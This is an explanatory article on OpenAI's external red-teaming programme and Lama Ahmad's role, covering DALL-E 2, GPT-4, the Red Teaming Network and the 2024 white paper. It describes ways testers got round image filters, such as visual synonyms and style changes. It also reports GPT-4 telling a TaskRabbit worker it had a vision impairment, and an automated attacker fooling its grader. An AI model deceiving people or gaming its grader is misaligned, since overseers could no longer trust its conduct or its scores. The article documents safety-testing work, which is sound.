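# Lama Ahmad and the OpenAI staff who ran external red teaming

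## The people behind the programme and the first outside testers, for DALL-E 2 in 2022

Lama Ahmad is a policy researcher who led external red teaming at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and the DALL-E image generators. Red teaming is the structured probing of an AI system to find flaws, harmful outputs or unexpected behaviour. External red teaming is done by people who do not work for the developer, usually at its invitation. From 2022 Ahmad and a small group of colleagues recruited academics and other specialists to test OpenAI's models before release. The testers' findings informed decisions about who could use a model and what it would refuse to do. The industry had no agreed standard for such tests at the time.

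The term "red team" comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the attacker to find holes before a real intruder does. In *Red Teaming AI Systems*, Ahmad (2024) explained to an audience at the OpenAI Forum that the practice changed when it was adopted in AI. An AI red team looks for misuse, but also for what goes wrong when an ordinary user makes an ordinary request. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, a submission to the US standards institute, also includes harmful results from "benign or expected inputs" among the things a red team should look for, along with new capabilities that change what a model could be used for.

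A company can do much of this with its own staff. Four of the OpenAI staff later set out their methods in a white paper, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). They consider internal teams useful early on, and wherever trade secrets or legal concerns make outside access impractical. They write that outsiders bring knowledge the staff lack, such as of medicine or the politics of a region, and reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. The outsiders' independence is limited, though, because insiders have seen the early results and usually make the first decisions about what to test. The outsiders then narrow or widen that list.

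Much of what the public knows about these exercises comes from system cards, which OpenAI publishes with its models to describe their risks, tests and mitigations. Mitigations are measures that reduce a risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), for example, covers expert red teaming, evaluations of the main risks and the steps the company took in response. OpenAI writes these cards itself, so readers see its summary of the testers' work.

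### Ahmad and her colleagues

Ahmad graduated from NYU Abu Dhabi in 2019 with a degree in social research and public policy. In NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Real Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, she credited a second-year class called Politics of Code with changing her direction. According to her biography at The Asia Foundation, where she is a trustee, she spent a year after graduating as a Luce Scholar at the UN Pulse Lab in Jakarta, studying the ethics of data-driven technologies in Indonesia and Southeast Asia. She then joined Facebook's Open Research and Transparency team, which worked on the effects of Facebook and Instagram on society, including on elections.

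At OpenAI, Ahmad joined the Policy Research team. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Lama Ahmad* describes her role there as leading partnerships and research on the risks and social impact of AI. By March 2024 her role also covered the Researcher Access Program, third party assessment and auditing, and projects to gather public input. She told NYU Abu Dhabi that part of the job was finding the right people to have in the room for a given problem, a description that also fits recruiting a red team. Later that year, the programme for her invited talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, *Human and AI Evaluations for Safety and Robustness Testing* (Ahmad, 2024), gave her title as Technical Program Manager, Trustworthy AI. *Speakers & Panelists*, from the SoLaR workshop at the language-modelling conference COLM, also places her on the Trustworthy AI team and lists her talk on third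 party assessments.

Ahmad wrote *DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations* with Pamela Mishkin, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. It reported on the first external campaign and served as the model's system card. Brundage was then OpenAI's head of policy research. The credits on OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page name all five and Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on the policy team who had already been answering questions about bias in OpenAI's text models. Agarwal and Mishkin also wrote the 2024 white paper with Ahmad and Michael Lampe.

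### The campaign of early 2022

DALL-E 2 turns a written description, called a prompt, into an image. It learned to do this from a very large number of captioned images. OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments for two earlier systems, the text generator GPT-3 and the programming model Codex, but Ahmad and colleagues date the company's regular use of external red teaming to DALL-E 2.

In February 2022, before releasing DALL-E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for as many flaws as they could, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Ahmad later said that they came from universities and civil society organisations that had thought hard about disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery involving children. People did most of the early testing by hand, typing prompts and judging the resulting pictures, according to OpenAI's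 *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. This made sense for a new kind of system, because someone has to decide what a bad result looks like before a test can be automated, and in early 2022 there was little experience with image generators of this quality to guide that decision.

One of the red team's main suggestions was that OpenAI initially limit the release to trusted users, and the company did. When Vox reported on the preview, about 400 people had access, a mix of employees, board members and hand-picked academics and artists. They could use it only for non-commercial purposes. This was a change from GPT-3, when OpenAI let vetted companies build commercial products while scholars were still probing the model for bias. Asked about this overlap in 2021, Agarwal acknowledged it and said that "maybe that should change for future models."

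The restriction did not last long. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (18 May 2022) reported that users had already made more than 3 million images, that the company had improved its text filters, and that it would now admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. A beta release followed in July, and by the end of September anyone could sign up. OpenAI presented this as a way to learn more about the system from each wider group of users. Brundage made the same case to Vox, saying there is "a lot you can't predict" without real users. That is surely right, but it also means that the 23 testers did only the first round of checking, and early users found many of the problems.

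### Ketchup, toy guns and edited pictures

The campaign's best-known finding concerns what OpenAI's staff call visual synonyms, harmless things that look like forbidden ones. In an example from *DALL·E 2*, an issue of the newsletter Year 2049, a filter blocked a prompt for a man with blood all over his shirt, but DALL-E 2 would draw a man with ketchup all over his shirt. The two pictures could look much the same. Because the filter checks the words and any harm lies in the image, a user can get around the filter by asking for the harmless lookalike.

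Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers also found visual synonyms that got round the defences against sexually explicit images, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences in response before it deployed the system. In 2023, early versions of the next model, DALL-E 3, were still vulnerable to visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood. OpenAI acknowledged in that model's system card that they exposed a weakness in classifiers that judge the prompt. Such words are hard to block because they also have innocent uses. Blocking "ketchup", for example, would stop a few people from making gory pictures but would also stop many more from making pictures of hamburgers.

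The risk document separately covered "spurious content", its term for explicit or violent images that the prompt neither requests nor hints at. Its example was a request for toys that produces realistic guns. Unlike someone using a visual synonym, who may well be trying to evade the filter, this user has done nothing wrong. Spurious content is also harder to test for, since experts trained to think like attackers don't naturally type innocent requests. Ahmad and her co-authors admitted that their coverage of it was limited and that it needed much more red teaming. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) addressed that gap with a public challenge in which volunteers searched for innocent-looking prompts that yield harmful images. One prompt it collected was for sleeping kittens with big claws and red paint on their stomachs.

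Inpainting raised a different difficulty, because whether a prompt was harmful could depend on the picture being edited. The feature let a user select a region of an existing picture and describe what should replace it. In a New York Times report archived by the AI Incident Database, one of the system's developers erased a trumpet from a picture of a teddy bear, asked for a guitar, and got one between the bear's arms. "A bottle of whisky" is a harmless prompt for a picture of a kitchen table, but applied to a photograph of a politician at the wheel of a car, it would produce disinformation. A filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish the two. In her 2024 talk, Ahmad used inpainting as an example of a feature that needs both qualitative and quantitative assessment.

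OpenAI responded by banning all uploads of pictures of people. Ahmad explained the ban as a deliberate effort against misinformation and disinformation about people, but did not say whether the idea came from the testers. The ban meant that nobody had to judge each edit. It also prevented harmless uses such as tidying up a family photograph, and it did not stop users from generating misleading pictures from text alone.

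### Bias, which no filter removed

The campaign had less effect on stereotypes. The risk document contained examples of gender and racial bias in DALL-E 2's images for prompts as plain as "lawyer" and "flight attendant", so OpenAI knew of the problem when it released the preview. In trying to address it, the staff had filtered sexual images out of the training data, partly because such images disproportionately harm women. Vox reported that the model then drew fewer women overall, presumably because the filter had removed so many pictures of women.

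Later in 2022, OpenAI tried another way to reduce bias. Its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique applied when a prompt mentions a person but gives no race or gender, as with "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. Outside researchers soon noticed that DALL-E 2 appeared to be quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to people's prompts, according to a New Scientist report listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*.

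If so, the associations inside the model stayed as they were and the system only changed the prompt. That still helps a user who types "firefighter". But the figure of 12 comes from the company's own test, and it measures whether people saw diversity in the images, which is only part of what critics meant by bias. The technique doesn't apply to prompts that specify race or gender, so any stereotypes the model associates with "a Black man" or "a woman" would still appear. Kai-Wei Chang, a computer scientist at UCLA quoted in America's Black Holocaust Museum's *No quick fix*, thought that engineering could only partly solve the problem, since an AI system will reflect the biases of the society that produced its data. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, complained to Vox that the field had no standard way to measure bias. Without one, red teamers who find an objectionable picture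 cannot easily show that the next version of the system is better.

### Ahmad and Farid on KQED

In September 2022 Ahmad defended the process on the San Francisco public radio station KQED, alongside Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley. In the published interview, *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, she said that outside researchers had helped OpenAI develop its mitigations and make sure they worked. She said it was important that the thinking had not come only from people at the company.

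Farid called OpenAI's safeguards thoughtful, if imperfect, and doubted that other companies were taking as much care. But he thought the care might not matter. Shortly after DALL-E 2 came out, a comparable image generator called Stable Diffusion appeared as open-source software, in Farid's words "with zero guardrails". His laboratory had a copy running within an hour. Anyone who wanted a violent or sexual picture of a named person could now use Stable Diffusion instead, and in Farid's view the least restrictive product available sets the level of protection for everyone. Google, by contrast, had refused to release its own generator, even to Farid, who wanted it for forensic analysis.

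The argument is strong against the testers' work on deliberate misuse but weak against their work on harmful images that users didn't ask for. Someone who sets out to make a fake will use whichever tool allows it, so closing a loophole in DALL-E 2 protected the victim only until an easy substitute appeared, which took a matter of months. A user who asks for a toy and gets a gun, or asks for a lawyer and gets a stereotype, isn't looking for a tool without rules, so it matters to them whether someone tested the one they are using.

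OpenAI's staff acknowledged in the risk document that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest in similar technology by showing what was possible. Brundage told Vox that some researchers inside OpenAI were keen to release DALL-E 2 because they could see others catching up. The red team advised OpenAI to release the model slowly, but it had no say over what competitors did once they had seen the pictures. Ahmad told KQED that the company thought about how to deploy such a system, and also asked, "should you even deploy at all?" Farid, speaking of synthetic media in general rather than DALL-E, was not fully convinced that anyone should have built it.

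## Recruiting experts for GPT-4 and the Red Teaming Network, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the language model it later put behind ChatGPT, in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. Ahmad and five colleagues from the DALL-E 2 work contributed to the new model's system card, and Agarwal led safety for the launch. DALL-E 2 only generated images, but people would ask GPT-4 for legal advice, computer code, propaganda and chemistry, so the staff needed testers in each of those fields who could tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one.

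### Who tested GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the company engaged "more than 50 experts". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, gives the number as 41 in *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies. OpenAI also thanked 41 outside testers by name when it released the model in March 2023. The larger figure may include experts who did other work, such as the forecasters OpenAI asked how the launch might speed up competition between AI companies.

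OpenAI first picked areas of risk and then looked for people with research or work experience in them. It chose areas where earlier language models had caused problems or where users were showing more interest. The list had 13 fields, including fairness, chemistry, nuclear risks, law and education. Ahmad and colleagues later wrote that the priorities for GPT-4 were the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act alone and seek power. They explain that staff generally set such priorities by asking where a new model's abilities have probably grown, what has gone wrong before and how people are likely to use it.

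Staff began with a guess about the most dangerous areas, had the experts probe them, adjusted the list, and repeated the process as they added mitigations. The experts first tested an early version of GPT-4 that followed instructions and had few safeguards, then versions closer to the final one. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen testers, reports that each spent 10 to 40 hours over several months. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour, or roughly $1,000 to $4,000 in total.

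OpenAI acknowledged biases in this selection. The testers tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding people favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worry about. The Frontier Model Forum case study repeats much of the card's wording but omits this acknowledgement and changes "many risks still remain" to "some risks still remain".

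### What they found

Testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that this would help people without scientific training most. The model was also often vague or wrong, especially in long answers, and testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. Yet Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. Both accounts can be true if suggesting a compound falls well short of engineering one, but someone who read only the system card would be less worried.

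The same card describes a test in which a red teamer connected GPT-4 to other software, including a search tool for scientific papers and a catalogue of chemicals for sale. The tester started with a harmless leukaemia drug, used the connected system to find alternative compounds, and ordered one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package still reached the tester's home. GPT-4 could not have done this alone, and several of the testers Murgia interviewed said such connections were their main worry.

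Cybersecurity experts found GPT-4 able to explain some weaknesses in short programs but poor at writing code to exploit them. It was better at drafting phishing emails when it had background on the target. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it could not. In one task the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it answered that it had a vision impairment. ARC could not train the model further for these tasks and did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI accepted that no one could rely on the result until ARC repeated the work on the final version.

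Two testers with less typical backgrounds found faults that the others could easily have missed. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, told Murgia that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me". According to OpenAI's system card, staff designed and tested the mitigations mostly in English and from a US-centric point of view.

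Staff added red teamers' prompts to the data used to teach GPT-4 when to refuse. OpenAI reports that the released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, though it is not known how much of that improvement came from the outside testers. Lauren Kahn, who looked at military uses, told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer during the testing.

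### Two testers' accounts

Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, interviewed Paul Röttger for the technology news site Sifted. Röttger had co-founded Rewire, which makes software for detecting toxic content, and OpenAI approached him in autumn 2022. He asked the model for things like a recruitment message for al-Qaeda or advice on self-harm. He reported the harmful answers, OpenAI worked on them, and the model refused when he later tried the same prompt.

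A refusal on the second attempt shows that OpenAI fixed the model's response to that prompt, and perhaps to others like it. Röttger was more concerned about uses that nobody had thought of, since people can ask these models for anything and the models will usually try. He also raised the problem of "awful but lawful" content. Private companies were deciding whether models should produce it, with little oversight from auditors or governments.

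Nathan Labenz gave a harsher account in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published in November 2023. He ran a video company that was an OpenAI customer, and asked to join the red team after trying an early GPT-4. He said that about 30 people took part, only half were engaged, and most had little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI gave them little guidance. He worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

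Labenz asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for releasing the model and got no answer. He took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had not yet used GPT-4. The company then removed him from the red team for talking to people outside OpenAI. This is Labenz's own account. His count of 30 doesn't contradict the official 41, because he left months before the launch. He still supported GPT-4's release and later praised much of OpenAI's safety work.

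### The Red Teaming Network

In September 2023 OpenAI invited applications to the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of paid outside experts. Until then it had assembled a new group before each major release, though some testers returned. The 25 outside testers OpenAI thanked for their work on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, included Röttger, Kahn and Aviv Ovadya, who had all tested the original. Recruiting for each launch concentrates testing at the end, when a company has the least time to change anything. OpenAI wanted to call on members throughout a model's development and to hear from a wider range of people. It also promised that members could discuss methods and findings with each other between campaigns, which might have helped Labenz, who did his testing almost entirely alone.

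The call named 26 domains of interest, twice as many as the GPT-4 list. OpenAI listed them in no particular order, but they fall roughly into five groups.

| Group | Domains |
|---|---|
| Natural sciences | Biology, chemistry, physics |
| Computing and security | Alignment, biometrics, computer science, cybersecurity, human-computer interaction, privacy, steganography (hiding messages inside other content) |
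| Human and social sciences | Anthropology, cognitive science, economics, languages and linguistics, political science, psychology, sociology |
| Professions and services | Child safety, education, finance, healthcare, law |
| Social and political harms | Fairness and bias, misinformation and disinformation, persuasion, political use |

Six of the new domains were in the human and social sciences, more than in any other area. The earlier list had no obvious place for an anthropologist or a linguist.

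Applicants needed expertise in a relevant domain, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. OpenAI also looked for people from different parts of the world, people from underrepresented groups and people fluent in more than one language. It did not require technical ability or experience with AI. These criteria address nearly all the biases that OpenAI had admitted six months earlier, but requiring demonstrated expertise will still tend to favour people with degrees and established careers.

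### What the terms meant for independence

OpenAI paid members for their time on a project, which could be as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and their work could stay confidential indefinitely, but they could still publish their other research. OpenAI chose who joined each project. It said it would look for the right fit and bring new perspectives into later campaigns.

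OpenAI decided who tested, what they tested and how much of the results the public saw. It responded to concerns about secrecy by saying it had already published many red team findings in system cards and blog posts. It also described the network as a complement to outside checks such as third-party audits, which is fair and a more modest claim than saying the network was independent.

Kang, Pentland and colleagues (2024) called companies' researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute for independent access. They found that such programmes represent too few communities, have too little funding and lack independence from corporate incentives. OpenAI's external red teaming is a different kind of scheme, but the point about incentives also applies to it, because a tester whom OpenAI stops inviting loses access. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) raises similar worries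 about non-disclosure agreements and conflicting incentives, mainly for companies' own employees. It also describes the GPT-4 testers as coming primarily from trust and safety and cybersecurity, which is too narrow, since they included an English teacher at a community college.

For people who work on AI, early access to an unreleased model is probably a stronger incentive to stay quiet than a payment of a few thousand dollars. Labenz, who took no money, wrote that he had kept quiet for a year partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI. But more than a dozen GPT-4 testers talked to Murgia within about a month of the release, and some were critical. Early access also complicates the rule against conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers often have their own research or business interests, and that seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage.

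### Whether the testers became more varied

A nurse or a lawyer with a full-time job can spare five hours, so the network is open to people who could never have put in as much time as Labenz did. But five hours is not long to learn how a new model behaves, and Labenz thought that testers had underestimated GPT-4 because they didn't know how to prompt it. A varied membership also doesn't guarantee a varied group of testers in each campaign, because the company picks only a few members for each one.

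The best evidence of change is from 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. Their self-reported fields of expertise are the same 26 domains, in the same order, as in the network's call, which suggests that OpenAI drew on the network. Ten people tested the earliest version in March, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. Nine of the 25 people thanked for testing GPT-4V are also among the named GPT-4o testers. The number of countries doesn't show how the hours were divided among them, but the testers came from a much wider range of places than the earlier group, which had a single African member.

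### Ahmad's talk at the OpenAI Forum

OpenAI posted Ahmad's Forum talk in March 2024, three months after applications to the network closed. Ahmad called red teaming a "full stack policy challenge", using a software term for work on every layer of a product. According to the Forum's summary, the work begins when a model is still an idea, continues throughout its development and involves several teams. A finding might lead staff to retrain the model, block certain keywords or write a new policy.

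Ahmad argued that a company needs people from many fields to understand the ways a model can fail. Automated red teaming, in which AI models generate the test cases, was increasingly useful, but she thought human experts were still crucial for finding subtle risks it might miss.

Some in the audience worried that a model trained to avoid sensitive topics may refuse legitimate work in the life sciences and healthcare. A microbiologist's everyday question can resemble a request for help with a weapon. Ahmad answered that red teaming is a tool for measuring risks over time, not a definitive solution, and stressed the need to balance safety against usefulness.

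That is accurate, but it would not have helped a biologist whose questions the model kept refusing. OpenAI had already seen this problem in an early version of GPT-4, which refused harmless requests. Staff had the model rewrite forbidden prompts into very similar but permitted ones, then checked that it didn't refuse them. Varied testers also help here, because a working biologist would quickly run into a needless refusal.

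### The network after 2023

When applications closed on 1 December 2023, OpenAI said it might reopen them. Its application page still listed them as closed in June 2026, and there appears to be no public record of a reopening and no full public list of members. System cards name many of the people who tested a particular model but don't identify which of them belong to the network. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, called the network "extensive" but gave no figures.

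OpenAI has since also recruited testers through its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April 2026 and invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers". The program offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make the model answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions. The network had paid testers for their time whether or not they found anything.

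## The 2024 white paper: how a campaign is run and what it cannot show

OpenAI described external red teaming in six system cards, from DALL-E 2 in 2022 to the o1 models in 2024, but readers had to piece the method together from them. Ahmad, Agarwal, Lampe and Mishkin set it out in one place in a white paper dated 21 November 2024, which appeared on the preprint site arXiv in 2025. They wrote it partly as a guide for other developers.

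Ahmad and colleagues give four aims for using external testers. Testers can discover new risks when a model gains an ability or a new way of interacting with people. They can stress test mitigations, as they did by using visual synonyms against DALL-E. They can supply specialist knowledge, as when scientists helped judge how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. They can also provide an independent assessment, which should make the results easier to trust. This last aim is the hardest to reconcile with the Red Teaming Network's terms, under which OpenAI chose and paid the testers.

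### Planning a campaign

A red teaming campaign is one scoped round of testing of a particular model, system or type of risk. Staff begin with their open questions about the model and with threat models, which describe how harm could occur. The white paper sums these up as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answers determine whom staff invite. GPT-4 required scientists and security specialists, while for DALL-E 3, knowledge of misleading images and bias mattered more. Where a reliable test already exists, staff may not need human testers.

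An appendix pairs each area of testing with sample questions. In medicine and law, testers look for overconfidence and invented citations. For persuasiveness, they ask whether a model has become more willing to form emotional attachments. In chemistry or cybersecurity, they ask whether a model changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved in doing something dangerous. To judge that change, they have to know how people do the work without the model.

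Staff then choose which version of the model to hand over. The authors describe four levels of access.

| Version tested | What it is good for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no mitigations | Seeing early abilities in time to shape the first safety training | Hard to use, may understate what the finished model can do, and may need to be built specially |
| Before release, some mitigations | Checking refusals, and abilities that later training added | Differs from what the public will get |
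| Before release, mitigations in both the model and the surrounding system | Checking some of the system's other defences | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the real product |
| After release | Testing the whole product, including its tools and enforcement | The public already has it |

The version without safeguards often doesn't show the worst case, because a model that has not yet had its later training is bad at following instructions. The Alignment Research Center ran into a related problem when it tested an early GPT-4. Early findings leave the most time to change something, but they are also the most likely to be obsolete by launch. Ahmad and her co-authors think these four levels are enough to judge the risks of releasing a model, but they accept that finding the full extent of its abilities may take deeper access.

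Testers' instructions depend on the campaign's purpose. Those looking for unknown risks can explore freely, while a structured campaign specifies the topics, the threat models and the format of the results. API access lets testers run many prompts quickly, and the consumer product shows them what a user would see. OpenAI has also used a feedback platform that displays several answers side by side.

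Testers usually record the prompt, the output, the type of problem, and a risk rating with their reasons for it. Those reasons later help staff who lack the tester's expertise decide what to do about the finding.

### DALL-E 3, from a finding to a repeatable test

After a campaign, staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the example breaks it. If no policy applies, they either write one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. In practice, the company's policies determine the outcome. Ahmad later joined speakers from outside OpenAI at the research institute Data & Society for a public discussion of who gets to define "harm".

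Paying experts to repeat checks on every new version would be slow and expensive, so staff try to turn findings into automated evaluations, in which software supplies the prompts and scores the answers. In the clearest example, DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in the defences against misleading images, sexually explicit content and pictures of self-harm. The model refused many requests for misleading photographs or drew them unconvincingly, but OpenAI reports in the system card that testers got around this by asking for a different style, such as security-camera footage. They also obtained pictures of public figures by hinting at who they meant.

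Staff used GPT-4 to generate many similar prompts from the testers' prompts. In ChatGPT, a language model reads the user's request and writes the prompt for DALL-E 3. Staff also used GPT-4 as a classifier to check that this language model either refused each bad request or rewrote it enough to make it harmless. In one case, the language model changed a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach to one for "a political leader" doing so. Rewriting was not always enough, because early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew a public figure whom the prompt did not name.

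For public figures, OpenAI therefore also checked the images. GPT-4 wrote 500 requests, software labelled the faces in the resulting images, and people reviewed the labels. The early version produced a public figure in 2.5% of the images and the launch version in none. The system card does not say whether the requests were based on the testers' prompts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how strongly a run of prompts without a failure supports a lower failure rate. Suppose the true failure rate is either *p* or half of *p*. A run of *n* prompts without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))ⁿ. With *p* at 2.5% and 500 prompts, this factor is about 0.002, which is very strong evidence for the lower rate. With *p* at 0.1% and 520 prompts, it is 0.77, which gives a sceptic little reason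 to change their mind.

The formula assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, which is doubtful when one model wrote them all. It also doesn't cover other kinds of request. When OpenAI tried 500 prompts from early users, chosen because they were likely to produce public figures, about 0.7% still did. The system card also suggests that a filter that handles experts' attacks can miss much of what ordinary people produce. On a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, the first version of the filter for sexual images scored 98.4 on a test set labelled "redteam" but only 63.7 on one from early users. OpenAI later raised the second score to 85.1.

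Refusals also have a drawback, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. In 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 with an image generator built into GPT-4o. In one evaluation in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), letting the chat model refuse requests raised the safety score from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 0.941 to 0.856.

### The voice that nobody was testing for

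An automated evaluation can only check for problems that someone has thought of. When the outside testers tried GPT-4o's spoken conversation, they found rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice in its replies without being asked to. The same ability could help a fraudster impersonate someone.

OpenAI's existing tests would probably have missed this, because a correct answer in the wrong voice would have passed. According to the model's system card, staff had made many of the tests by converting written questions into speech, and they normally scored only the words of the reply.

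The company then trained the model on a few approved voices and added a classifier that monitors the model's speech and cuts it off if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. It also raised some false alarms, and OpenAI warned that it might end non-English conversations more often than necessary. A perfect score on a company's own test set is weaker evidence than it sounds, but there was no sign of any test for this fault before the campaign.

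Recordings of the testers' accents also helped staff build tests of whether GPT-4o performed worse for some speakers than others. On four standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did slightly but not significantly worse with a varied set of human voices than with OpenAI's synthetic ones.

### Automated attackers, and why Ahmad still wanted people

OpenAI released a study of automated red teaming on the same day as the white paper. Automated systems tend to repeat one attack that works or produce a wide range of attacks that don't. To address this, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, used one model to list many different goals for an attacker. They then trained another to pursue those goals by trial and error, rewarding attacks that succeeded and that differed from its earlier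 attempts. In tests against GPT-4 Turbo, an older training method succeeded 96% of the time, but its attacks were almost identical and scored 0.02 for diversity. Simply asking a model for attacks scored 0.24 for diversity but succeeded 1% of the time. The full version of the new method succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.14 for diversity. These figures count any unsafe answer as a success. When the researchers counted only attacks that achieved the assigned goal, the success rate of their multi-step attackers fell to 3%, because the attackers had largely learned to ignore the goal.

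Ahmad discussed both papers with MIT Technology Review for *How OpenAI stress-tests its large language models* (2024). She said that automated red teaming can find many behaviours but human testers bring more diverse perspectives, and that OpenAI was still working out how the two fit together. The 3% figure supports her view. An attacker trained on an existing definition of unsafe content gets better at finding that content, and no definition in use at the time would have led it to check for the user's own voice.

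### Harms that take two

Some harms do not show up in a model's output. If a hiring manager trusts a fluent but mistaken summary of a candidate, the damage comes from how the manager uses it. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024), which Ahmad wrote with Lujain Ibrahim, Saffron Huang and Markus Anderljung, proposed "human interaction evaluations", which study people as they use a model. Unlike red teamers, who test the model, the people in these evaluations are subjects of the test.

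The paper sets out three stages. Researchers first name the harm and decide whether to measure the total risk, the risk a model adds to existing tools, or the risk left over after mitigations. They then describe the user, the system and the task. Finally, they choose what to measure, which may be the result or the course of the conversation.

Hiring is one of their two worked examples. Managers would assess candidates either alone or with a model that summarises documents, looks up information and scores each applicant. Researchers would record how the managers questioned the model, how accurate and fair they thought it was, and whether they regretted their decisions.

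The four designed this experiment but did not run it. They expected objections about cost, unrepresentative volunteers, the ethics of exposing people to hateful or manipulative text, and results that nobody can replicate after a company updates its model. Their remedies include shared testing tools, reporting rules like those for medical trials, wider recruitment and careful debriefing. Where an experiment would be unethical, they suggest that records of past use may be a substitute. But they note that companies hold most of those records, so outsiders would again depend on the developer for access.

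### Six limits

Ahmad and colleagues list six limits of external red teaming:

- Results date, because companies keep changing models after testing them.
- It costs a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have.
- It can harm the testers, who have to think like attackers and look at disturbing material. The authors are especially concerned about members of marginalised groups, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.
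- It produces dangerous information, such as a working method for getting round a model's safeguards.
- Early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their research or business.
- As models improve, people need more and more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

The need for expertise is probably the most serious of these in the long run. More money can pay for more testing or better support, but it doesn't help when a model gives a chemistry answer that no chemist understands. Ahmad and her co-authors hope that automation will reduce the load and let people concentrate where they add most. That helps with cost and with exposure to unpleasant material, but someone still needs the expertise to check whether the automated assessments are right.

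OpenAI's announcement of the two papers mentioned dated results, dangerous information and the need for expertise, but left out cost, harm to testers and unfair advantage. All three omissions concern how the programme treats people or who can afford it, though a short post has to omit something.

### The critics

Two outside experts raised objections in the MIT Technology Review article. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that nobody can properly test a general-purpose model. Nazneen Rajani, who ran the startup Collinear AI, worried that using a model to test itself may give lenient results.

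Strait's objection is largely right, and Ahmad and her colleagues come close to agreeing when they write in the white paper that no single process will capture every consideration. Their partial answer is to test products as well as models. In the last phase of the GPT-4o campaign, testers held live conversations through the iPhone app. But that was only one app, and other companies later built the model into products those testers never saw.

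For rare harms, the objection is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model has one of two possible failure rates, one twice the other. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean results cannot halve the odds that it is the true one. Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. If a tester would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten, a single failure to break the model is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones would be hard to measure. But they are a good argument for paying experts. They are also a reason for caution about attack success rates, since an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models cannot distinguish between them.

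Rajani's worry applies directly to DALL-E 3, where GPT-4 wrote test requests and then judged whether a language model had refused or rewritten them properly. A blind spot in GPT-4 could affect both steps, though human review gave some protection in the public-figures test. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge a related open problem in their own work, where an automated attacker can earn its reward by fooling the grader instead of the model under test.

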